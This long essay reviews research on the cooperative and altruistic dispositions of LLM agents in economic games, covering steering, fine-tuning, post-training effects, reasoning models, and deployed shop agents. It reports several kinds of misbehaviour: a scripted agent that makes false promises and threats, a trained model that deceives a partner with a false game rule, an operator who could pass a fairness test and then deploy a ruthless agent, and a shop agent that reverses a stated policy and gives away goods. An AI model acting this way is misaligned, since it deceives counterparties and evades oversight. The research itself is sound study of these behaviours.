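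In tests of risk-taking, altruism and creativity, both kinds of steering often changed behaviour more than a basic persona did. The advantage narrowed when the prompt included six worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning, so an operator without access to a model's activations can make up some of the difference with a better prompt.

The altruism test is hard to interpret. Agents accepted or refused ultimatum offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. Accepting a low offer helps the proposer, but a selfish responder would accept it too. So if steering makes an agent accept more offers, it could be making the agent more altruistic or more selfish.

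Steering can also help show whether a persona changes a model's preferences or merely hides them. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between two tasks at a time, such as solving a maths problem or writing fiction. They trained a probe to predict, from the activations, how strongly each model favoured a task when acting as an ordinary assistant, then used the same probe when the models took on other personas.

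One was an "evil" persona, whose preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. A probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have had a similar correlation with the evil persona's preferences. The actual probe's predictions correlated with them at 0.24, which is weak but in the right direction. In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues then strengthened the probe's direction on one task and weakened it on the other. Across six personas, reversing the two changes lowered the chance that the model chose the first task from about 95% to about 5%.

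These personas therefore seem to share some of the mechanism that marks an option as good, and the persona affects which options it marks. The team found no clear sign of a fixed set of preferences underneath all of them, which is some evidence against treating a persona as a mask over the model's real preferences. However, the experiments involved choosing tasks, not dividing money. The results also suggest a risk in steering. Strengthening the direction made the evil persona more evil on open-ended questions, so a setting that is harmless under one persona may be harmful under another.

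### Training in a preference

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with fine-tuning in GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The study used a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move, along with simple trust and ultimatum games. Without special instructions, GPT-4o cooperated far more than people do and hardly responded to changes in the payoffs.

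The team first rewrote the system prompt to describe the agent as either purely self-interested or partly moral. This changed average behaviour, but even the agent described as self-interested cooperated at high rates, and neither version adjusted to the payoffs as its description implied. This may be partly because GPT-4o is an older model, since the 2026 models that Abels and colleagues tested did become selfish when given a selfish persona. Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the prompt. With the original instructions, OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated.

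Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples each, all from the prisoner's dilemma. In the examples for the "rational" version, the player maximised its own expected payoff. In those for the "moral" version, the player gave equal weight to that payoff and to what it would earn if the other player followed the same strategy.

When mutual cooperation paid 45 points each, and defecting on a cooperator paid 90 and left the other player with 10, the moral version returned cooperation only 32% of the time. The moral rule doesn't favour returning cooperation at these payoffs, because a player who is equally likely to move first or second averages 45 if everyone returns cooperation, but 50 if everyone cooperates when moving first and defects when moving second. When mutual cooperation paid 55 or more, the moral version always returned cooperation.

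The next table gives averages over several sets of payoffs, except in the last row. In that row, the proposer offers 15 of 100 points, and a refusal leaves each player with 10.

| Share of choices (%) | People | GPT-4o | Rational version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first player | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Returns cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Repays an investor | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
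| Accepts 15 points | 81 | 54 | 0 | 2 |

Fine-tuning produced two clearly different agents, but neither fully followed its formula. As first player with the payoffs above, the rational version always cooperated. It predicted that half of its partners would return cooperation and that 47% would cooperate even after a defection. If those predictions were right, defecting would have earned about 50 points on average and cooperating about 28, given that mutual defection paid 15 points each. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training examples caused this, because many of them made cooperation the best first move.

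The mismatch is greater in games left out of the training. A selfish trustee never repays, but the rational version repaid 55% of the time. A selfish responder prefers 15 points to 10, but the rational version always refused the 15. The moral version almost always refused too, although its rule also implies accepting. Training on one game changed behaviour in others without transferring the intended preference.

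It may still have made the agents less dependent on later instructions. When two agents set prices as competing sellers, the choice between a prompt that encouraged collusion and one that encouraged competition changed GPT-4o's prices most, the rational version's less, and the moral version's least.

### Generosity with someone else's money

An operator who can set an agent's generosity still has to decide how generous it should be. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people what is appropriate when a language model acts for someone else (the principal).

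In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated all 11 whole-pound splits of 10 pounds in a dictator game. Some read that a person had made the decision, and others that the person had delegated it to a language model. In the second, 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it was to refuse each possible offer in an ultimatum game. In some versions both players were people, in others a model made the offer, and in others a model responded to it.

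Ratings ran from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Participants could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer, so the ratings measure what participants thought the shared norm was. The table shows how much ratings changed when a model replaced a person.

| Amount given or offered, out of 10 | Model divides the money | Person refuses a model's offer | Model refuses a person's offer |
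|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17 | −0.01 |

In the dictator game, people considered an equal split the most appropriate choice whether a person or a model made it, but they rated every gift from 0 to 7 pounds as less appropriate when it came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people expect models not to be stingy. However, ratings fell about as much for the equal split as for stingy gifts, so some participants may have objected to delegating the decision to a model at all.

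In the ultimatum game, participants thought it more acceptable to refuse an offer of more than half the money if it came from a model than if it came from a person. Niszczota and Antoniou take this as disapproval of a model that is too generous with its principal's money. The evidence is indirect, because refusing an offer of 8 pounds also costs the principal the 2 she would have kept. People may just think it less rude to turn down a model's offer than a person's. In the dictator game, where participants rated generous gifts directly, they did not rate gifts of 8 to 10 pounds as significantly less appropriate from a model.

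Participants saw no significant difference between a model refusing an offer and a person refusing it. They seem willing to let a model enforce fairness for someone, though they are uneasy about letting it divide the money.

### How loyalty can remove fairness

An agent that follows its instructions can be less generous than both its underlying model and its principal. In Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, a dictator gives half if b, which measures her dislike of having more than the other player, is above 0.5, and nothing if it is below. Suppose the principal and the model would each give half when playing for themselves. If the principal tells the agent only to get her as much money as possible, the agent acts as if b were zero and gives nothing.

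Telling the agent to do what its client would want may not help if it has to guess her preferences. Suppose that half of all clients have a b of 0.7 and half have a b of 0.2. If they made their own decisions, they would give 25 points out of 100 on average. An agent that can't tell them apart serves them best on average by using the mean, 0.45, so it gives nothing for any client, including the fair-minded half.

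Ordinary ideas about handling other people's money have the same effect. A financial adviser who gives away a client's savings does something worse than one who misses a chance to be kind. This may partly explain why several models in Cook and colleagues' study gave far less as advisers than when acting for themselves. An agent could avoid the problem by asking the client how she wants other people treated, or the operator could make an equal split the default where no price or contract determines the division.

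### Whose disposition is it?

A disposition can still be useful to an institution even if the operator could easily have changed it, because the institution needs the agent to behave predictably while the two are dealing with each other. In Abels and colleagues' experiments, the weights estimated in one game usually tracked those in another about as well as the intended weights did. The model and its persona together therefore had a fairly stable disposition, although a few sentences of instruction could have given the same model a very different one.

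An agent's social disposition is best understood as partly the operator's, because the operator chooses its instructions. Institutions can therefore regulate the operator, who can be fined. Reading the instructions would not be enough to predict the agent's behavior, though. A general chatbot prompt made some models more generous, and GPT-4o remained highly cooperative when given a description of a selfish agent. A regulator would learn more by testing the agent as the operator has set it up, in several games and under the incentives it will face at work.

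The test result would no longer apply once the operator changed the prompt, which takes seconds and which the other party to a deal can't see. An operator could pass the test with a fair agent and then deploy a ruthless one. If operators had to keep a tamper-proof record of the model and instructions behind each transaction, a court could at least run the same agent again after a dispute.

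## Do the dispositions come from human text or from later training?

An agent has some default way of treating others even if its operator writes nothing about fairness. Researchers explain that default in three ways. A base model may pick up a tendency to cooperate from the human writing it learns to predict, in which people mostly praise cooperation and condemn cheats. Later training may instead add the tendency, because raters prefer considerate answers. Training for task success may weaken it, since a model rewarded only for correct answers may get better at finding the highest-scoring choice, which in a one-round social dilemma is to defect.

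| Explanation | Base model | After training on examples and ratings | After rewards for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed from human text | Cooperates | Little change | Little change |
| Added by training for helpfulness | No consistent cooperation | Cooperates more | Little change |
| Eroded by training for task success | No prediction | No prediction | Cooperates less |

All three could be partly true, because one stage of training can remove what another added. To separate them, researchers need to compare the same model at several stages.

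### Seven model families before and after training

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for seven families of open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. It used three versions from each family: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (training on sample answers), and a later version that the developers had trained further on preferences or rewards.

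Copies of the same version played each other for 200 rounds, under 84 sets of payoffs. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round, included an instruction to maximize long-run points, and showed either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. In six of the seven games, players chose whether to cooperate. These included a public goods game, a shared resource game, a trust game and a donation game, in which each of three players can give up points to benefit the other two. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, and in the assurance game, a joint project benefits players only if enough of them join. The table shows average cooperation in five of these games when the prompt showed the last 40 rounds.

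| Cooperation (%) | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| Shared resource | 65 | 31 | 23 |
| Donation | 54 | 14 | 10 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Assurance | 87 | 76 | 78 |

On average, the base models cooperated most. This is consistent with cooperation coming from human text, and is evidence against helpfulness training as the main source. There are exceptions, such as Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, which contributed to the public good in 84 to 91% of decisions, compared with 48% for its base model.

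Preference and reward training also made models more generous in some single decisions. In a one-round public goods game, the most heavily trained versions contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the fine-tuned ones. The difference disappeared in repeated play, so a developer that tested only single decisions could wrongly conclude that its training had made a model more cooperative.

### What a base model's cooperation means

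High cooperation is evidence of goodwill only if people cooperate less when cooperating does less good. In the donation game, let R be the total benefit to the other two players for each point the donor gives up. A donor who considers only the current round and values the others' points at w times her own gives if wR is above 1. Her w must be above 0.42 when R is 2.4, and above 0.91 when R is 1.1. A group of people who vary in goodwill should therefore give less as R falls.

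The base models did not give less as R fell. They gave in 54.3%, 52.9%, 53.7% and 54.3% of decisions when R was 2.4, 2, 1.4 and 1.1. Repeated play could explain why the rate did not fall, but not why it was only about 54%. If the others would stop giving for good after a refusal, even a selfish player should give whenever the chance of another round is at least 1/R. That threshold is at most 91% here, and the chance stated in the prompt was 99%, so a player who understood this would give nearly all the time at every value of R.

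The results for each family show where the 54% comes from. The last column covers the seventh game, the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim a sum. If the claims differ, both players receive the lower amount, with a bonus for the player who claimed less and a penalty for the one who claimed more. Cooperative players make high claims, which the column shows on a scale from 0 (the lowest permitted claim) to 100 (the highest).

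| Base model (final version) | Base gives, R = 2.4 / 1.1 (%) | Final version gives, R = 2.4 / 1.1 (%) | Base model's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100 / 100 | 3 / 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeekMath | 96 / 96 | 6 / 4 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 (Tülu 3) | 91 / 93 | 7 / 5 | 27 |
| Mistral (Zephyr) | 47 / 47 | 19 / 12 | 32 |
| InternLM2 | 43 / 43 | 41 / 33 | 37 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 / 1 | 2 / 0 | 86 |
| Qwen3 (Nemotron-Cascade) | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 58 |

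Three base models almost always gave, two gave a little under half the time, and two almost never gave. None changed how often it gave by more than 2 points between the highest and lowest return. SmolLM2 looks like the most generous, but in the traveller's dilemma it claimed close to the minimum. A model that always picked the first option on a list would behave this way if the lists began with the cooperative action and the lowest claim. Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so their "choice" may be just the most likely next word.

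Some base models did respond to the payoffs. When the cost of volunteering rose from an eighth of the benefit to seven-eighths, OLMo 3's base model cut its volunteering from 83% to 30%. It and the Qwen3 base model also joined the assurance project, where joining can benefit the player, about 90% of the time or more. But they hardly ever gave in the donation game, where giving always lowers the donor's payoff in that round. This pattern looks more like self-interest than goodwill. Both models are also recent, and some developers now add worked problems and sample instructions to the text they use before post-training, so the models' behavior may not reflect ordinary human writing alone.

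Later training usually made models more sensitive to incentives. When the return on each contributed point fell from 0.8 to 0.4 in the public goods game, contributions fell by about 3 percentage points in the base models and by about 10 in both later versions.

### Why a longer record hurts trained models more

*COOPSHIFT* also follows up *The Memory Curse*, in which agents often cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. Extending the visible history from 2 rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.9 after preference or reward training. Cooperation fell in all seven model families at both later stages, but rose in five of the seven base models.

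In six of the seven families, the decline was larger after fine-tuning than before it. The exception is InternLM2, whose base model lost 7.6 points and whose fine-tuned versions lost less than 3. The average extra decline after fine-tuning is uncertain because there are only seven families, and the spread between them implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 13.7 points.

Liu and colleagues describe this as post-training amplifying a "memory curse". A longer record wouldn't reduce giving by a model that gives 99% of the time whatever happens, because that model never responds to defections. If training teaches a model to respond to its partners, a longer record gives it more defections to respond to, and two such models can reduce each other's cooperation. Some of the extra decline may therefore come from models that cooperate conditionally, as institutions need, but don't forgive enough.

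Two further tests support this reading. In one, the researchers gave the trained versions records from finished public goods games and either showed or hid what the players had done. When more rounds were likely, showing the players' actions lowered contributions by 16 points after fine-tuning and 22 after preference or reward training. When the prompt announced a final round, it still lowered them, by 16 and 12 points respectively. Past play doesn't affect which choice earns the most in a final round, so the models seem to have been reacting, at least in part, to how others had behaved. However, the size of this effect varied widely between model families.

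The other test, which included the base models, kept the past record the same and changed only whether the prompt announced a final round or a 99% chance of another. The prospect of more rounds raised restraint in the shared-resource game by 6 points in base models, 14 after fine-tuning and 25 after preference or reward training. It made little difference in most of the other games, so training made models take more account of the future only in some situations.

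### Do rewards for correct answers erode cooperation?

About 70% of the extra decline with longer histories had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample answers. Rewards for task success therefore cannot be the main cause of the extra decline in these model families.

DeepSeekMath is the best evidence that later training erodes cooperation. Its base model contributed to the public good 99% of the time, its fine-tuned version about 36%, and the version trained with rewards on mathematics about 4%. The larger drop again came with fine-tuning, before any training with rewards.

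Nemotron-Cascade is a better test because Nvidia released the model after each of several reward stages. The table shows average cooperation in five games with 40 rounds visible. These results come from a separate run with slightly different payoffs.

| Stage | Cooperation (%) |
|---|---|
| Base | 46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45 |
| Human preferences | 39 |
| Following explicit instructions | 53 |
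| Mathematics | 54 |
| Programming | 53 |
| Repairing software | 52 |

Training with rewards for mathematics and programming left cooperation almost unchanged. Training the model to obey explicit constraints on its answers had the largest effect, raising cooperation by more than 14 points. That stage also nearly eliminated the model's response to payoffs, which returned during later training. These results come from one model family and don't settle the question, but they show that a model can learn to solve problems with checkable answers without becoming less cooperative.

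### A tendency attached to a word

Behaviour alone doesn't make clear what a base model has learned. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, looked at how the choice to cooperate or defect develops inside the model. "Nash play" here means mutual defection, the outcome of a one-round prisoner's dilemma from which neither player can gain by changing only her own move.

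Four models played 50 rounds against copies of themselves and answered in one word. Llama 3 70B and two Qwen 2.5 models cooperated in every round, despite instructions to maximise their own payoff. Llama 3 8B almost always defected.

A language model processes text in layers, each of which adjusts the activations from the layer before. Normally, the model converts only the last layer's activations into word probabilities. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the same conversion after every layer, a technique called the logit lens, and compared the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect". In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, "Defect" was more probable through the first 24 of 32 layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% in the second-to-last layer and fell to 39% in the last.

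To test whether such activity affects the decision, the researchers isolated one direction in the activations at layer 22 and fixed its strength at 20 different values. As the strength increased, the probability of "Cooperate" rose steadily from 0 to about 93%. That direction clearly influences the choice, but the method for finding it is less reliable. When the researchers repeated the search with new prompts, they found an unrelated direction, and fixing its strength in the same way had little effect.

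Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also applied the lens to base Llama 3 8B. The probability of "Cooperate" passed 60% by layer 13, peaked near 99% and stayed high through the final layer. On this evidence, instruction training partly restrained a tendency the base model already had. They suggest that the tendency comes from human writing, but present this as an interpretation because they did not vary the training text. The base model's figures come from an older set of prompts. Replacing those prompts moved the instruction-trained model's peak from about 80% to 95%, so the exact size of the difference between the two models is uncertain.

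The tendency depended on vocabulary. When the researchers renamed the two actions "Circle" and "Square", the three larger models' cooperation fell from 100% to between 36% and 52%, and the late rise inside Llama 3 8B disappeared. In six randomly generated social dilemmas with the same neutral names, the larger models cooperated in at most 39% of rounds.

Llama 3 8B's defection was just as superficial. It cooperated 2% of the time when the prompt named the game, but 51% on average when the name was removed and the payoffs and the words for the two actions stayed the same. It had apparently recognised the prisoner's dilemma and given the textbook answer, which is to defect. These models may well have learned from human writing that cooperating sounds better, but an agent that sets prices or delivery dates will seldom see its choices labelled as cooperative or uncooperative.

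### Internal features that change giving

Some of what a model learns about generosity carries over between situations. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which gave away 46% of its money in the dictator game under a neutral prompt. The model gave 49% when the prompt described it as a "generous" decision-maker and 22% when that one word was changed to "selfish", so its default was close to what it gave when told to be generous.

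The team recorded the model's activations under both prompts and used a sparse autoencoder, as Fan and colleagues did, to find which features differed. They repeated this with eight reworded pairs of prompts and kept 2,048 features that differed in the same direction every time.

They then reran the generous prompt with some of these features' values replaced by those recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing the values of about 330 features that are especially active on reasoning problems reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Doing the same for an equal number of features chosen at random from the remaining candidates reduced giving by 0.6 points.

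Finally, the team removed the persona and added the whole generous-minus-selfish pattern to the model's activations. Playing the investor in the trust game, the model sent 43% of its money instead of 16%. When they subtracted the pattern, it sent 3%. The same intervention moved ultimatum offers and public goods contributions in the expected directions and hardly affected the answers to three arithmetic puzzles. This makes it less likely that the model memorised a separate answer for each game, although all of these games are famous.

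Zhang and colleagues tested only the instruction-tuned model, so their results do not show when it acquired these features. Running the same search in base Llama 3.1 8B would help answer that. If adding the pattern also raised giving in the base model, and raised it most where giving helped others most, the case that models absorb generosity from human text would be much stronger than it is from the base models' cooperation rates alone.

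### Does reasoning make models selfish?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, the source of some of the punishment results above, takes its title from a disputed theory that people cooperate by instinct and become selfish when they deliberate. Li and Shirado compared four conventional models with reasoning counterparts from 2024 and early 2025, running each one-shot game 100 times.

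| Without → with reasoning | Share given in dictator game (%) | Cooperates in prisoner's dilemma (%) | Contributes to public good (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The reasoning models gave and cooperated less in every family, but Claude's decline was slight outside the dictator game. The change in punishment differed by family. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punished less in all three punishment games. DeepSeek's and Anthropic's punished less when a player had failed to cooperate with them, but punished more as observers and demanded larger offers in the ultimatum game.

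Lower cooperation also reduced groups' earnings. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o cooperated less as the rounds went on. In groups with two agents of each model, cooperation settled below 50%.

The table cannot show that training for correct answers made these models selfish, because reasoning models differ from conventional ones both in their training and in how much they write before answering. Li and Shirado tested the effect of writing more by asking GPT-4o to work through a series of steps, without changing its parameters. With 15 steps, its contributions to the public good fell from 96% to 33%. But the content of the steps may have encouraged selfishness. GPT-4o wrote them, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty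 and "ensure self-interest".

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos similarly found that Llama 3 70B went from cooperating in every round to defecting in almost every round when it reasoned before choosing. Both Qwen models also cooperated much less. (On the paper's scale, a distance of zero from equilibrium means mutual defection, although the paper treats Llama's result as full cooperation.) The prompt told the models to maximise their own payoffs, so reasoning may make a model better at pursuing the goal it is given, which would look like greed whenever that goal is a high score.

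Newer reasoning models only partly fit the pattern. GPT-5.2 defected in every last round with a generous partner, and o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated in Lu and colleagues' games. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in every last round where GPT-5.2 defected. Anthropic's models were also the exception in Li and Shirado's study and had the highest cooperation rates among the 25 models that Affonso compared. Reasoning evidently doesn't have to make a model selfish, although comparisons between companies can't show what Anthropic does differently.

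### What agents can be said to inherit

In the weakest sense, an agent inherits a human disposition if training on human writing makes it favour cooperative answers. There is fairly good evidence that some models do inherit dispositions in this sense. Base Llama 3 favoured "Cooperate" before any instruction training, and the Llama 3.1 base model usually cooperated across five of *COOPSHIFT*'s games. But the OLMo 3 and Qwen3 base models almost never donated in the donation game, so not all models show even this weak inheritance.

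Institutions also need agents to inherit the conditions under which people cooperate. People give more readily when giving does more good, and they withdraw from those who exploit them. Most of the base models did little of this, and the post-trained versions did somewhat more. The models may have learned this behavior in post-training, or they may have picked it up from human text but been unable to use it until they could follow the rules of a game. None of these experiments can distinguish between these explanations.

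People also shape post-training by writing many of the sample answers and rating the results. A disposition learned there is still human in origin, but it reflects the habits of a population less than it reflects what a company asked a small group of people to reward.

The evidence suggests that both matter: human text supplies a loose preference for cooperating that often depends on wording, and supervised fine-tuning has the most influence on how that preference changes. Lu and colleagues made GPT-4o stop returning cooperation altogether by training it on only 400 worked examples. Training for helpfulness can raise cooperation and training for task success can lower it, but neither effect is consistent across models and settings.

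This conclusion rests mostly on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the base versions of their leading models, so outsiders cannot check whether Claude's cooperation or GPT-5.2's last-round defection existed before post-training. Both companies can also change post-training between releases, so customers cannot assume that a new version will treat people as the last one did just because both learned from much the same human writing.

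## Can cooperative agents be exploited, and how do agents behave in practice?

A partner who discovers that an agent cooperates unconditionally can exploit it. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. Over ten rounds against a constant defector, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 points and the defector earns 50. Tit-for-tat loses only the first round, so it earns 9 and the defector 14. Cooperating throughout would earn the partner 30 points against either agent, so even a selfish partner has a reason to cooperate with tit-for-tat, but also to defect against the unconditional cooperator.

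People usually limit their losses when others exploit them. They stop contributing when others stop, they remember who cheated them, and some will pay to retaliate. An agent that keeps no record of past customers cannot remember which ones cheated it, and an agent trained to please may be slow to stop contributing or to retaliate.

### One bad member in a group of four

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, put one uncooperative agent into groups of four that shared a simulated fishery, a pasture or an environment they could pollute. In each round the agents talked and then chose how much to take. Each game lasted 12 rounds unless the resource ran out first.

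Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the uncooperative agent's script. It drafted five plans, threw out any that broke the rules, scored the rest on criteria such as likely gain and how hard they would be to detect, and revised the best one after every round. The plans covered six kinds of behaviour: open greed, false promises, threats, grabbing early, panic buying, and punishing others' breaches by overusing the resource. The table averages over all six.

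| | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Units per agent, all cooperative | Units per agent, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 120.0 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 120.0 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 58.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 51.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 62.3 | 20.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

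In Kulshreshtha and colleagues' experiments, only the two OpenAI models' cooperative groups were perfectly stable, though the paper's summary says this of cooperative groups in general. Mistral 7B's groups collapsed in the first round even though they contained no defector.

The defector probably did badly too. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same, was about 0.3 in the GPT-4.1 mini groups. If the three ordinary agents took a units each, the defector took b, and the average was m, then

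Gini = 3(b − a) / (16m).

With m at 47.7, the defector collected about 105 units and each of the others about 29. In a fully cooperative group, the defector would have collected 120. The same calculation for GPT-5 mini gives the defector about 99. These rough figures suggest that the scripted agents wrecked the resource without profiting from it. A selfish agent that looked ahead would have held back more, at least until the last rounds.

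The behavior of the other three agents is less clear. One agent in four can account for at most 25% of all the decisions to take something, but 34% of decisions in the GPT-4.1 mini groups exceeded the sustainable amount, so some of the ordinary agents must also have taken too much. They may have retaliated, joined a rush for what was left, or kept taking their usual amount from a shrinking stock. Only retaliation would resemble the way people defend themselves, and the published averages do not distinguish between these explanations.

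Games ended fastest when an agent was openly greedy or grabbed resources early. Groups lasted longer with a liar, and longest with a punisher, which did no harm until another agent broke the limit. In one sample plan, the punisher warned that it would take 40 units in every remaining round if anyone took more than 8. This is a grim trigger strategy, and in a commons it ruins the innocent members along with the offender.

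### Opponents that learn

An opponent that is being trained can learn what a particular victim will put up with, which a scripted opponent cannot. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned it points. They first had Qwen, Llama and Gemma models play against themselves, with each player rewarded only for its own earnings. All of them ended up greedy in all three games tested. Rewarding Nemotron-Cascade for solving mathematics problems had hardly changed how much it cooperated, so what a model is rewarded for seems to matter more than whether it is trained with rewards.

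One of the three games, Trust-and-Split, depends on honesty. Two players divide ten coins. Each has a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message and then claims some number of coins. If the claims total more than ten, the program divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Players who tell the truth and leave all the coins to the winning hand average 50 points each per round, compared with 27.5 if both always claim all ten coins and get five each.

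Piche and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model against the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, whose parameters stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps, the small model was gaining at the large one's expense, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock, which GPT-OSS accepted. In the example they print, GPT-OSS's written reasoning works through the arithmetic without raising the possibility that its partner was lying. GPT-5 nano also accepted the false rule, though this result comes from a single training run. Both larger models were set to low reasoning effort, and accepting a false rule of rock-paper-scissors shows gullibility as much as kindness.

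To produce an agent that would resist, the team adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a choice according to its advantage, meaning how much better the agent did after that choice than it usually does. The adapted method strengthens a choice according to

own advantage + c × P × partner's advantage,

where c is a positive constant and P is a running total of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. Suppose that sharing costs the agent 2 and benefits the partner by 3, and that c is 1. If recent rounds have gone well and P is 1, the sum is −2 + 3 = 1, and training strengthens sharing. If they have gone badly and P is −1, the sum is −2 − 3 = −5, and training weakens it. The formula builds in reciprocity, with no mention of fairness or guilt.

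The next table gives points per round, with the first-named player's score first. In the second game, players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and each can see what the items are worth to the other.

| Pairing | Trust-and-Split | Hats, books and balls |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator and defector | 17.5 / 50.6 | 68.3 / 141.7 |
| Two defectors | 27.5 each | 82.5 each |
| Two trained agents | 41.6 each | 109.8 each |
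| Trained agent and defector | 26.2 / 30.0 | 82.0 / 86.5 |
| Trained agent and cooperator | 44.9 / 37.1 | 134.0 / 102.7 |

Against a defector, the trained agent earned nearly as much as another defector would have, while an unconditional cooperator lost heavily. When the team trained a new opponent to earn as much as possible against the trained agent, the opponent learned to cooperate because no other strategy earned more.

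The last row shows that these agents took more than their share from partners that never retaliated, whereas a conditional cooperator should return kindness in full. An agent that cannot defend itself is therefore at some risk even from agents trained to cooperate.

The method is also unreliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents (without those two runs, pairs of trained agents would have averaged about 46 points), and three attempts with an Olmo 3 model failed completely. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards, which a rival firm would not hand over. All three games have only two players. A simpler alternative, telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat, worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the other two games, where the agent has to work out for itself whether a move such as claiming seven coins counts as defection.

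Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that this problem is general. Developers mostly train and test models on tasks that do not react, while people, firms and other agents change their behaviour once a system is in use. The paper does not test this argument experimentally, but Piche and colleagues' results fit it. A deployed model with fixed parameters is easy to exploit because its opponents can practise on it for as long as they like.

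### A shopkeeper that could be talked round

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a messaging service. Customers persuaded it to give them numerous discount codes and to lower prices it had already quoted. They also got some goods free, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

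The model had no instructions to be generous. Willison's blog post *Project Vend*, named after the trial, quotes the system prompt, which told the model that it owned the business, that its task was to "generate profits", and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Some of Claudius's losses were unrelated to kindness. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that sells online for $15, and it priced metal cubes below cost because it had not looked up what they cost. Ignorance is a less likely explanation for the discounts, since Claudius had just agreed that they made no sense. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too quick to grant requests, which is plausible, but nobody ran the shop with a model that lacked this training. The customers were also unusual in that they tried to make Claudius misbehave, though it refused their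 orders for dangerous items.

A second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, with better tools and a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The chief executive refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credit, so some of the generosity continued in other forms. The chief executive and the shopkeeper ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic notes that they shared the same blind spots. The same problem is likely when a firm uses one copy of a model to supervise another.

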